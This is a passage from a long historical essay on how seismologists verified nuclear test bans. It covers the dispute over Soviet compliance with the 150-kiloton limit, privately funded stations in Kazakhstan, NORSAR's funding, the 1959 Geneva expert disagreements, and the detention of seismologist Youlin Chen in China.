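The office found that, depending on the method used, about ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to break the limit. All the Soviet results were within the error expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. The office concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with compliance.

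It also found that seismology could estimate yields to better than a factor of two. DARPA had combined three measures of explosions in Nevada, based on P-waves, surface waves and another type of wave that travels through the crust. Individually, these had uncertainty factors of 1.45, 2.13 and 1.74. Together they had a factor of 1.33, because their random errors were independent and partly cancelled. If each of *n* independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√*n*, so three methods with a factor of two each have a combined factor of about 1.5. But averaging can't remove an error that affects every test at a site in the same way, and to correct for that, seismologists needed a Soviet explosion of known yield.

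Panel members did not have to endorse the report, so Bache's membership does not show that he agreed with it. Van der Vink's later article with Paine is not independent support for the report's conclusions, because van der Vink directed the study. But the panel's mixed membership made it hard to argue that the office had overlooked the government's evidence, and administration witnesses who attacked the report gave no technical reasons.

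### Measuring an explosion on site

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield.

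Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3 and called it a direct measurement, but its estimates also depend on the properties of the rock and on careful placement. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could match CORRTEX's accuracy once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

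CORRTEX couldn't detect secret tests, because the country being monitored had to invite the technicians in beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that some people in the government saw this as a virtue, because the more time negotiators spent on a technique that couldn't help verify a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. His admission supports van der Vink and Paine's view that the argument about yields was partly a way to delay a test ban. It doesn't prove that Alewine, Bache or the seismologists at AFTAC shared that aim.

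Other decisions prolonged the uncertainty. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, building on the work of privately funded American scientists there. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

The Soviet Union had meanwhile suggested that it and the United States calibrate each other's test sites with both seismic and on-site methods. Teams visited the two sites in January 1988, and later that year each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment.

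The American test came first and embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. Two cables put the yield at about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to the *Washington Post*, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the limit, giving it a benefit of the doubt that American officials had not given Soviet tests. The department was probably right, since both cable readings were well within CORRTEX's margin of error for a legal test.

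The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekström (1989) estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from body waves and surface waves combined. They used calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the test, so they could not have adjusted the curves to fit the result. Lewis quotes them as concluding that the experiment supported the earlier findings about the size of Soviet tests and compliance with the treaty.

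On-site measurement could easily have shown they were wrong. If the true bias had been 0.2, an analyst who used 0.35 would have underestimated the body-wave yield by about a third, so an estimate of 113 kilotons would have meant a real yield of about 175. A method accurate to a factor of 1.3 should usually distinguish the two.

The explosion showed that the method was sound, so seismologists could rely on it when they went back to the old records. But one explosion could not calibrate every part of a large test site or show directly what the Soviets had fired in 1979 or 1982. Washington kept the yields it had received from Moscow secret, but outsiders could use yields that a Soviet journal printed in 1989. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of these with signals recorded in Norway and found that all four seismic measurements were within a factor of 1.3 of the printed yields.

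### What settled the matter

Neither side fully conceded the political argument. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely" violation, but still reported to Congress that past evidence suggested a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. After the two governments had negotiated long new verification protocols, the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. Senators could vote for the treaty because they trusted the new arrangements or because the Cold War was ending, without deciding who had been right about the old tests.

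Researchers answered the scientific question mostly with open data. Sykes and Cifuentes reached roughly the right answer in 1984 from published records and released American yields, and Evernden had worked out most of the argument by 1977. Access to secret data was not necessary to reach that answer and did not guarantee it. Livermore had such access and found no cheating, while officials with at least as much access kept alleging it.

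Who paid people is an even poorer guide. The Defense Department paid for the research that revealed the bias, and DARPA improved the methods used by critics of its own office director. The government employed people on both sides. Official interests probably mattered more in deciding which errors the government would tolerate. An agency that feared missing a violation had a reason to keep the correction low, and an administration that opposed a test ban had little reason to object.

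While the bias remained an inference, an official could say that secret evidence pointed the other way, and a senator had no means of judging. Another paper by Sykes could not have changed that. A calibration measurement made beside the explosion with the administration's preferred instrument was much harder to dismiss as the work of test-ban campaigners. The two countries could have begun calibrating with exchanged yields in 1976 but waited until 1988, and most of the argument took place between those years.

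## Could scientists get money and data from outside the Defense Department?

American seismologists had instruments running near the Soviet test site in July 1986, two years before the two governments measured an explosion there. Private foundations paid for them. Other scientists got money from the National Science Foundation, which supports civilian research, or worked for institutes abroad. All of these routes worked to some extent, but each left seismologists dependent on defence money, a government's permission, or both.

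### Private money, Soviet permission

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), first thought of putting seismometers around the Nevada test site to detect secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he said he soon realised that nobody would pay for this, because it would look like taking the Soviet side. A colleague suggested monitoring both the United States and the Soviet Union, so concern about donors' reactions shaped the project before it had any funding.

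Cochran also needed someone who could get Americans into Kazakhstan. He later recounted that in October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would allow foreign seismometers around its main test site. On 28 May 1986 Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement to put three stations around each country's test site.

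NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million and described the project as the group's largest ever. ARPA's budget for seismic research that year was $15 million, according to the National Research Council, so NRDC, an environmental group, was planning to spend about a sixth as much. Cochran recalled describing the agreement to a meeting of funders in New York and leaving with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. In *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), Berger, Brune and colleagues, who set up the stations, acknowledged major funding from the MacArthur Foundation.

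NRDC had no seismologists, so Cochran asked Charles Archambeau, by then at the University of Colorado, to recruit some. Jonathan Berger and James Brune led the team at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California that installed and ran the stations under contract. Scientists from the University of Nevada also took part. Brune had disliked working on Pentagon contracts. Archambeau said other seismologists stayed away because they feared losing their Pentagon contracts.

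The foundations replaced the Pentagon as the source of money, but the new sponsors also wanted a particular answer. NRDC's status report described the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, whereas a neutral sponsor would have asked whether it was one.

The team reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it had no permission to travel near the test site. To get permission, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum accepting that their joint work could succeed even if the stations recorded no weapons tests. The Americans could then go to Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site, where they opened the first station on 9 July.

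NRDC had promised that the stations would help improve estimates of the yields of weapons tests, yet it had agreed in writing that it could do without recording any tests. This concession had no practical effect at first, because Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985, but the tests resumed in February 1987.

The project had other limits. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), a history published in Russian, the Soviet side gave the Americans maps and geological and seismic data and let them choose where to put their stations, but kept them off the test site. A July 1986 news report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, quoted Cochran as saying that the stations would run for a year, after which the partners would decide whether to continue. Moscow could therefore have ended the project by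 declining to renew it.

### Washington's permission

The scientists needed their own government's cooperation too. Before going to Moscow, DeWind and Cochran briefed the State Department. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, sent DeWind a short letter asking him to keep American policy in mind, and they took this as permission to go ahead. The Commerce Department quickly approved the export of the equipment.

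NRDC reported that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, had publicly criticised the project, but that other people in the executive branch had quietly helped NRDC. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, recalled in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Christopher Paine* (2026) that Perle was furious to learn that American scientists were working in the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

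The administration had more control over the Nevada half of the project. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method it preferred for measuring yields. The Soviet side said this was the wrong delegation to attend those events. Its seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 but could not enter Nevada, so they chose the sites there from information their American colleagues supplied. The stations around the Nevada test site did not start operating until early 1988.

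### What the project achieved

The scientists tested their stations with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. They found that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could detect explosions of about 10 tons, locate them and estimate their size. They also confirmed that P-waves lose less energy under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, which had been the central issue in the dispute about Soviet yields.

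Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed seismologists who had taken part in the project and concluded that specialists in both countries already knew most of the results. They thought the project mattered because it showed the public and politicians what seismology could do.

On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Paine, who worked for one of the measure's sponsors, had put up a display about the Soviet stations in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. Nobody knows how many votes the display changed, and the measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. But a display designed to win a vote on nuclear testing made the project hard to present as ordinary research.

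### Were the scientists advocates, or tools of Moscow?

NRDC campaigned for a test ban, briefed members of Congress and sent speakers around the country to promote the project. An opponent could point out that a campaigning group had hired Berger and Brune. That does not mean that either scientist would have misread a seismic record to please NRDC, and their measurements agreed with what other specialists already believed.

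The suspicion that Moscow was using the American scientists also had a good basis. On 9 July 1986, the day the first station opened, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved the project and told its propaganda department to promote it. *Pravda* was to interview Velikhov, and Soviet television was to show a station and talk to the Americans. Cochran himself said in 2026 that Velikhov had used them to promote *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness.

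The resolution also casts doubt on the often-told story that Velikhov acted without official permission. Cochran recalled that Velikhov invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed, and that he never got them. Paine likewise said that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo. That may be true of May 1986, but by July the party leadership had endorsed the project, after a memo from officials including the defence minister and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, both ministries had opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests.

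The Soviet partners were not independent of their own military either. They came from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth, where a special section provided scientific support for the defence ministry's test detection service. Soviet scientists could not follow the argument about their country's tests in library copies of Western journals. Amramina and Pilipenko write that censors cut out articles about the alleged violations, including those that defended the Soviet Union.

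NRDC replied that it was an "honest broker" between the governments and offered to hand the project over to Washington. The offer makes it less likely that NRDC only wanted to embarrass the administration, but it doesn't address the complaint that Moscow was getting good publicity. A better reply is that, in return for the publicity, Moscow had to give access to its territory, which American governments had long demanded.

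Openness could also produce findings unwelcome to Moscow. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran and three congressmen to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that the Pentagon said violated the treaty on missile defences, and Cochran agreed. But the visitors also measured the spacing of the radar's receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for directing a battle, contrary to the Pentagon's claim.

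The project gave American scientists funding from outside the Pentagon and data that AFTAC did not control. But they needed Soviet permission to collect the data, and they became easier to dismiss as campaigners.

Foundation money did not last either. After two or three years the seismologists had collected so much data that they wanted to move the stations. Paine, by then working for Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that transferred the work to the Air Force, which paid the Scripps team for another year or two. Cochran said this was done quietly.

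### A university consortium with two paymasters

Universities founded the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS) in October 1984, with support from the National Science Foundation. One of its aims was to help replace the worldwide network that ARPA had bought in the 1960s and then stopped maintaining. Berger and colleagues built the private project's stations in Kazakhstan to the specifications of the proposed new civilian network, so the two were compatible from the start.

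On paper, IRIS was closer to independence than NRDC. The National Science Foundation, which funded IRIS, did not test weapons or campaign against them, and it had no stake in whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton test limit. University scientists could also use the network's records without a security clearance.

But when IRIS set up stations in the Soviet Union, Congress paid for them from the defence budget. In three years ARPA provided more than five times what NRDC had expected to spend in its first year. The Pentagon was clearly a major funder of the stations most relevant to a test ban and had a say in their equipment, though this doesn't show what share of all IRIS stations it paid for.

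Defence funding does not seem to have stopped the consortium's staff from speaking publicly. Gregory van der Vink was working for IRIS in 1993 when he and Paine published their criticism of opponents of a test ban, stating that the opinions were their own and not their employers'. Publishing was less risky than it would have been in 1986, because the two administrations they criticised had left office or were about to.

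IRIS merged with another research consortium in January 2023 to form the EarthScope Consortium. The National Science Foundation and the Geological Survey now share the cost of the global network. University seismologists can now get good data from it without a Pentagon contract, but they depend on Congress to keep funding the two civilian agencies and on foreign governments to keep hosting the stations.

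### Norway takes over the bill

Seismologists outside the United States could also be dependent on the Pentagon. In August 1965 the Nordic foreign ministers agreed to explore a joint project to detect underground tests. A committee of their scientists studied where to put a large array but did not think it had the authority to propose who should pay for it. In May 1967 the United States offered to build an array in Norway at its own expense. The Nordic countries kept cooperating on research, but they never built a common station.

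*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* is an insider account by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all spent their careers at NORSAR, the institute that ran the array. Under a June 1968 agreement, ARPA paid to build and operate the array. Norway's defence research establishment received 41 million kroner for construction, equivalent to about 400 million today, in addition to American equipment.

The agreement allowed NORSAR to share its data openly, and the builders put the data centre outside the fence of the defence research site to signal this. American defence money therefore paid for open records in Norway, even though AFTAC kept its own records secret in the United States.

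The arrangement was vulnerable because the US government could change its mind. After 30 June 1971 either government could end the agreement with a year's notice. In April 1976 ARPA announced that it would pay for only a smaller version of the array, because it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations. In 1995 it offered to transfer three newer arrays to Norway, along with their running costs.

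NORSAR had seen this coming and asked the Norwegian foreign ministry for 10 million kroner a year. The ministry refused. It did have a programme on nuclear safety in the far north, however, mainly concerned with Russian reactors, waste and contamination, and NORSAR successfully applied to that. Ringdal and colleagues give the sums it received from the ministry:

| Year | Foreign ministry funding, million kroner |
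|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.1 |
| 1996 | 4.1 |
| 1997 | 5.1 |
| 1998 | 8.2 |
| 1999 | 15.3 |
| 2000 | 13.3 |

The jump in 1999 came when Norway ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and its parliament made NORSAR the national centre for monitoring it. NORSAR also became an independent foundation that July. Ringdal and colleagues say this ended NORSAR's reliance on American government money to run arrays in Norway. But they also describe years of unsuccessful lobbying as the ministry's contribution, adjusted for inflation, fell to about half its 1999 value. The contribution began to recover only in 2017.

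NORSAR now gets its core funding for test-ban work from Norway's foreign ministry, and the treaty organisation in Vienna helps pay for its stations. NORSAR also sells consulting and software. The ministry's money did not cover advanced research, so NORSAR competed for contracts from the US Defense and Energy departments. It won them almost every year from 1999 to 2021, usually enough to pay one or two full-time staff. It sometimes did this work with Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory.

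This tie is much weaker than the one NORSAR began with. If NORSAR lost an American contract, it would lose some research but its stations would stay open, so when it commented in 2026 on the alleged Chinese test, it had less to fear from Washington than it would have had in 1976. The Norwegian government strongly supports the test-ban treaty, but it has no nuclear tests to defend or conceal.

Norwegian money could not guarantee access to foreign data. From the early 1990s NORSAR exchanged records with a Russian centre at Apatity, near the Norwegian border. The transmissions stopped in September 2020, after new Russian rules barred sending such records to foreign organisations. NRDC had accepted the same risk of losing access in 1986.

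### Britain's defence seismologists

Britain had its own programme from early on, with seismic arrays in Britain, Canada, India and Australia. Its test-ban seismologists, the Blacknest group, belong to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the part of the Ministry of Defence that builds and maintains British warheads. They do not need American money to study explosions, but the ministry that funds them has at least as direct an interest in nuclear weapons as the Pentagon.

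Other governments were still willing to work with Blacknest's seismologists. During the negotiations for the 1996 treaty, one of them, Peter Marshall, chaired the international expert group that designed the monitoring system. The delegates knew who employed him, but their own experts could check the group's proposals.

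## Did rival governments treat each other's seismologists as neutral?

Governments have not always trusted foreign seismologists as much as they trusted Peter Marshall. In Geneva in 1959, American and Soviet scientists studied the same explosions and accused each other of distorting the results. Chinese state security officers arrested Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied North Korean nuclear tests, in Beijing in 2024, and the authorities later charged him with espionage.

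### Agreement in 1958

Washington and Moscow disagreed about the scientists' role before the scientists met. President Eisenhower wouldn't begin political talks on a test ban until experts had worked out a monitoring system, and Khrushchev at first rejected technical talks as a delaying tactic. In April 1958 Eisenhower wrote that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales, Moscow took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts' meeting was a formality. Washington meant that the experts should find out whether a treaty was feasible.

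The American delegates were all scientists. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a ban, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk, as "neutral". The secretary of state told reporters that he saw no need to give the delegates political guidance. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

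The scientists' only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check whether the ground first moved upwards at every distant station. Fedorov thought that existing seismic stations could do this. The Western experts objected that at most stations somebody could reverse the recorded motion by switching a few wires, and so make an explosion look like an earthquake. The West therefore would not rely on records from stations run by a party that might cheat, though the objection did not question Soviet seismologists' judgment.

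They also disagreed about how many stations a network needed. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110, and two American physicists calculated that monitoring down to 1 kiloton would take about 650. The British plan called for a number in between, and in August both sides signed a report recommending a system based on it. They did not settle who would decide when to inspect a suspicious site.

### New numbers from Nevada

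In October 1958 the United States conducted a series of tests called Hardtack II, several of them underground. According to Richards and Zavales, only two, LOGAN (5 kilotons) and BLANCA (about 20 kilotons), produced records good enough for judging the proposed network.

American seismologists used the new records to reconsider RAINIER, the one underground test the Geneva experts had been able to study. They lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because the seven best stations near it now seemed to have given unusually large readings. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones, so if an explosion of a given yield makes weaker waves, more earthquakes resemble it. They also decided that a P-wave had to be three times as strong as the background noise, instead of twice, to show reliably which way the ground had first moved. They concluded that the planned network could reliably identify events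 only down to about 20 kilotons, whereas the Geneva experts had expected 5.

James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, gave Tsarapkin this news on 5 January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but in November they sent scientists to discuss it in Technical Working Group 2.

Fedorov first objected to the Americans' seismograph, designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech, because its characteristics differed slightly from those in the 1958 report. He treated the report almost as a legal contract and argued that data from an instrument that did not match its specification did not count. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the specification. Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticised it.

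The Soviet side had better arguments about the data. Seismologists calculated BLANCA's magnitude by averaging readings from many stations, but fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded BLANCA and LOGAN were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Some of those were in a "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where waves arrive weak because a layer of slower rock deep below spreads them out. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko left out readings from this zone and from two Californian stations whose readings were far lower than the rest. Carl Romney, the Pentagon's seismologist, kept every reading. The American average was 4.8 and the Soviet average was 5.1.

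Both choices are open to criticism. The weak shadow-zone readings did lower the average for a reason unrelated to the size of the explosion. But Riznichenko's group had also dropped data from the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes, and a scientist who removes points after seeing how they affect the result can get almost any answer. John Tukey, a mathematician on the American side, said that other statisticians would look at anyone using the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Riznichenko said he would leave out the shadow-zone readings only until somebody had analysed how to correct them. Correcting them would have been the right remedy, but working out how required more explosions than anyone had recorded.

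Each side then fitted a line through its own magnitudes, with *Y* as the yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The lines are close together for large explosions and far apart for small ones, the ones that mattered for a ban. At 1 kiloton they differ by 0.55 magnitude units. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised this to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and, in their final report, to 3,000. The formulas account for less than half of that gap. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 should change the count by a factor of about 3.5, but the American estimate was more than eight times the final Soviet one. Some of the rest probably came from a separate dispute over which of three magnitude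 scales to use. Riznichenko remarked that an "unobjective seismologist" who wanted low readings would choose the scale the Americans had used.

### Which side was closer

Seismologists later measured the relation between magnitude and yield with far more data. The table applies the two formulas from 1959 and two later ones that Richards and Zavales give, for typical explosions in Nevada and at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

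| Yield | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Nevada, later | Kazakhstan, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For small explosions in Nevada, the true value was about halfway between the two sides' estimates. The same is roughly true of the earthquake counts. Modern seismologists estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4, which implies that about 9,000 are larger than a 1-kiloton Nevada explosion. The figure the scientists agreed on in 1958 was therefore nearly right, and in 1959 each side moved away from it by a factor of about three.

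For an explosion in Kazakhstan, the count would be about 2,700, very close to the final Soviet figure. This match was mostly luck, since the Soviet scientists were arguing about Nevada. They could not have known the count for Kazakhstan because their country had not yet fired a nuclear device underground.

Romney's testimony to Congress in 1959 was much too pessimistic. He said that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could not be distinguished from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Part of his error was excusable, because nobody had yet developed the comparison of body waves and surface waves that now identifies most shallow earthquakes. But Richards and Zavales find that he also overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated a network's ability to detect small events, and underestimated the magnitude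 of explosions. All three mistakes made a ban look harder to monitor. If they were independent, they would all err in that direction by chance one time in eight, so the pattern is only a weak reason for suspicion.

### Loyalty or uncertainty?

Barth concluded that the science was uncertain enough to allow both interpretations. That explains how honest scientists could disagree, but not why everyone's position matched their nationality. If ambiguous data were the only cause, at least one American should have agreed with the Soviets on some point.

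Dependence on governments can't be the whole explanation either. In 1958 Fisk and Fedorov had led the same two delegations, working for the same governments, and had reached agreement. The Americans also disagreed among themselves about policy. Albert Latter opposed a test ban and Hans Bethe was a prominent supporter of one, but together they presented the theory of decoupling, in which a country muffles a test by conducting it in a large cavity. Bethe had chaired a panel in early 1958 that was optimistic about monitoring, and he was now arguing against the policy he preferred. He most likely did so because he thought the physics was correct.

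The Soviet scientists first claimed that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory after several meetings but said nobody had shown it could work in practice. They had been wrong about the physics, though Latter had overestimated the effect.

Governments had the most influence over which questions their scientists were supposed to answer. A group that included the secretary of state told the American delegation to update the detection estimates using the new data. Fedorov's agenda excluded reopening those estimates, because the 1958 report was the technical basis for the treaty that Moscow wanted. The American instructions did not tell anyone to disagree with the Soviets. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they were saying, though official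 transcripts are unlikely to record private doubts.

The split was less complete outside the delegations. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on arms control, jointly suggested sealed automatic seismic stations. These "black boxes" would have reduced the need to trust the staff of a station in the other country. Research under Vela Uniform also showed that earlier American estimates of shallow Soviet earthquakes were too high, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40.

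Distrust could still lead scientists to doubt sound evidence. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. The Soviet government reported that the waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Nevada conditions. Latter said he did not accept this because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. It was reasonable to want details, but the claim was about right, and it was an early hint of the magnitude bias that later led American officials to suspect Soviet cheating.

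Soviet officials could also keep the scientists apart. During negotiations in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried to arrange for Frank Press, the only seismologist on their team, to meet Soviet colleagues. Their hosts said the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the Americans gave up on a complete ban and turned to the partial treaty.

### The arrest of Youlin Chen

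Chen moved from China to the United States in 1998, became an American citizen in 2011 and lived in Boston. News of his arrest first appeared in July 2026, in Landay's (2026) Reuters report *Exclusive-China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*.

Nobody seriously disputes that China is holding the U.S. scientist Youlin Chen. The State Department says he has been in detention since November 2024, and when reporters asked, China's foreign ministry did not deny that he was in prison, according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026). Reuters reports that Chinese authorities charged him with espionage on 1 May 2025.

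On 19 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated him "wrongfully detained", which makes his release a diplomatic priority. The label means that the US government considers the charges questionable and possibly political, according to ABC News' *China wrongfully detaining US citizen, State Department declares* (2026). No court has tested that opinion.

Reuters examined a paper that Chen wrote in December 2020 on the magnitudes of North Korea's six nuclear tests and how to tell them from earthquakes. According to its cover page, he wrote it for the State Department's arms control bureau and it was "approved for public release". This doesn't show that all his other work was equally open.

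Most other public details come from Chen's supporters. *US expert on underground nuclear tests detained in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) attributed even the detention and the spying charges to them and to Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts. Eric Lebson, a former US national security official, advises the family through Global Reach, a group that works to free detained Americans. He told Reuters that Chen worked for a government contractor and had never held a security clearance or done classified work. He said that the State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the North Korean research, and that Chen did it with Chinese academics, using Chinese data that was already public.

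Chen's wife, Yufang Rong, is also a seismologist but does not work with him. She and Lebson say officers arrested him at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024 as he was about to fly home after visiting family and lecturing on his work at two universities. She says interrogators have questioned him more than 100 times about the seismic signals of North Korean tests, that he has lost 30 to 40 pounds, and that he gets only poor-quality medicine. His lawyer could not see him for more than 13 months.

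Rong told the Associated Press that she had had no direct contact with her husband since his arrest (Tang 2026, *Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case*). She learns about his condition from American consular officials, who visit him and take down his messages to her. Chinese officials are always present, and Global Reach says that the visitors may not discuss the case. Her account of the interrogations is therefore second-hand, though it may well be accurate.

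### What China says, and what it might want

China's foreign ministry said there was no "wrongful detention". According to AsiaOne's *Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans* (2026), Beijing does not recognise the American designation and says it handles such cases under its own laws. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not answer questions from Reuters or the Associated Press. ABC News wrote in August that China had accused Chen because of research he did for the US government, but named no source. Chinese officials have not told reporters what secrets he is supposed to have obtained or passed on.

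His data was public, but that might not help him in a Chinese court. According to Landay, human-rights groups have argued that Chinese authorities can classify public data retroactively, which could implicate anyone who had possessed or shared it.

His supporters have offered two guesses about the motive. Lebson thinks China wants Chen's expertise so it can hide its own tests by decoupling. ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026) quotes Global Reach as saying the arrest was probably an attempt to learn how the United States detects tests. Both are possible, but Chinese officials could read Chen's published papers without arresting him, and if he never had a clearance, he had no authorised access to classified American methods. The US government publicly accused China of muffling a June 2020 test, but it did so 15 months after the arrest, so the accusation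 can't have been the cause.

In November 2026 Chen was still in detention, and no trial had been reported. President Trump had raised the case with Xi Jinping in May and September. On 19 November he told Reuters that an aide had raised it again during a summit in Shenzhen. Rong hoped that China would resolve the case before Xi's planned visit to Florida in December.

### Bias and allegiance

A biased seismologist leans towards a particular answer, perhaps because a sponsor wants it. Other seismologists can check the work for bias. For example, anyone with the station readings for BLANCA could calculate the average with and without the shadow zone and see how much the choice mattered.

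A government can treat a seismologist as a foreign agent and still accept all his results, because its claim is about whom he serves. Nothing reported about Chen's case suggests that China disputes his magnitude estimates for the North Korean tests. Accuracy might even increase the suspicion, because good methods are more useful to whoever funded them.

Latter faced both kinds of distrust in 1959. Fedorov pointed out that Latter had argued against a test ban in a book written with Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of one. "Why has he come here?" Fedorov asked Fisk. This was a fair question about Latter's motives, but the delegates needed calculations and experiments to learn whether a cavity muffles an explosion.

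China has some reason to see Chen's research as serving American interests. The State Department and the Air Force pay for such work because they want to detect other countries' nuclear tests, and China has a test site. But publishing research that a government finds useful is not the same as collecting secrets for it, and China has made no evidence public that Chen collected any.

Publishing data and methods is a good defence against accusations of bias but a much weaker one against accusations of spying. According to his advisers, Chen had worked with Chinese colleagues on open data and had just lectured about it when he was arrested. Private funding might not have protected him either. Foundations paid for the American stations in Kazakhstan in 1986, but critics at home still suspected the scientists of serving Moscow.

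## Whose judgment has counted in disputes since the 1996 treaty?

Since governments signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, American officials have more than once suspected that a small tremor near a rival's test site was a secret nuclear explosion. In August 1997 they suspected Russia, but open seismic records showed within weeks that they were wrong. In February 2026 they accused China over a tremor in June 2020, and outside experts could not tell whether they were right.

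### The Kara Sea tremor

In the summer of 1997, American satellite images showed technicians plugging holes and stringing cables at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Russian officials said they were preparing subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives blow apart plutonium without starting a nuclear chain reaction. The treaty permits such tests, and the United States carried out two in Nevada that year. Russia apparently conducted one on 14 August. Two days later a small tremor shook the region, and on 18 August the CIA issued an alert saying that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

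The Columbia seismologist Lynn Sykes later pieced together the mistake from press reports and open data. According to his *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000), government analysts first located the tremor with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and somebody then entered the position of an old nuclear test as the position of the tremor. Some early confusion was excusable, because the first analysis at the treaty's prototype data centre in Virginia also allowed for a source on land and found the signals similar to an explosion's, according to NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997).

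The Pentagon received better information on 21 August, when Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, faxed a long analysis and the seismograms to Ralph Alewine, who ran its Nuclear Treaty Programs Office. Sykes (1997) reports in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that Ringdal was confident the tremor had occurred offshore, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. Alewine had been in a similar argument in 1983, when he claimed that seismic signals showed Moscow was breaking the 150-kiloton limit.

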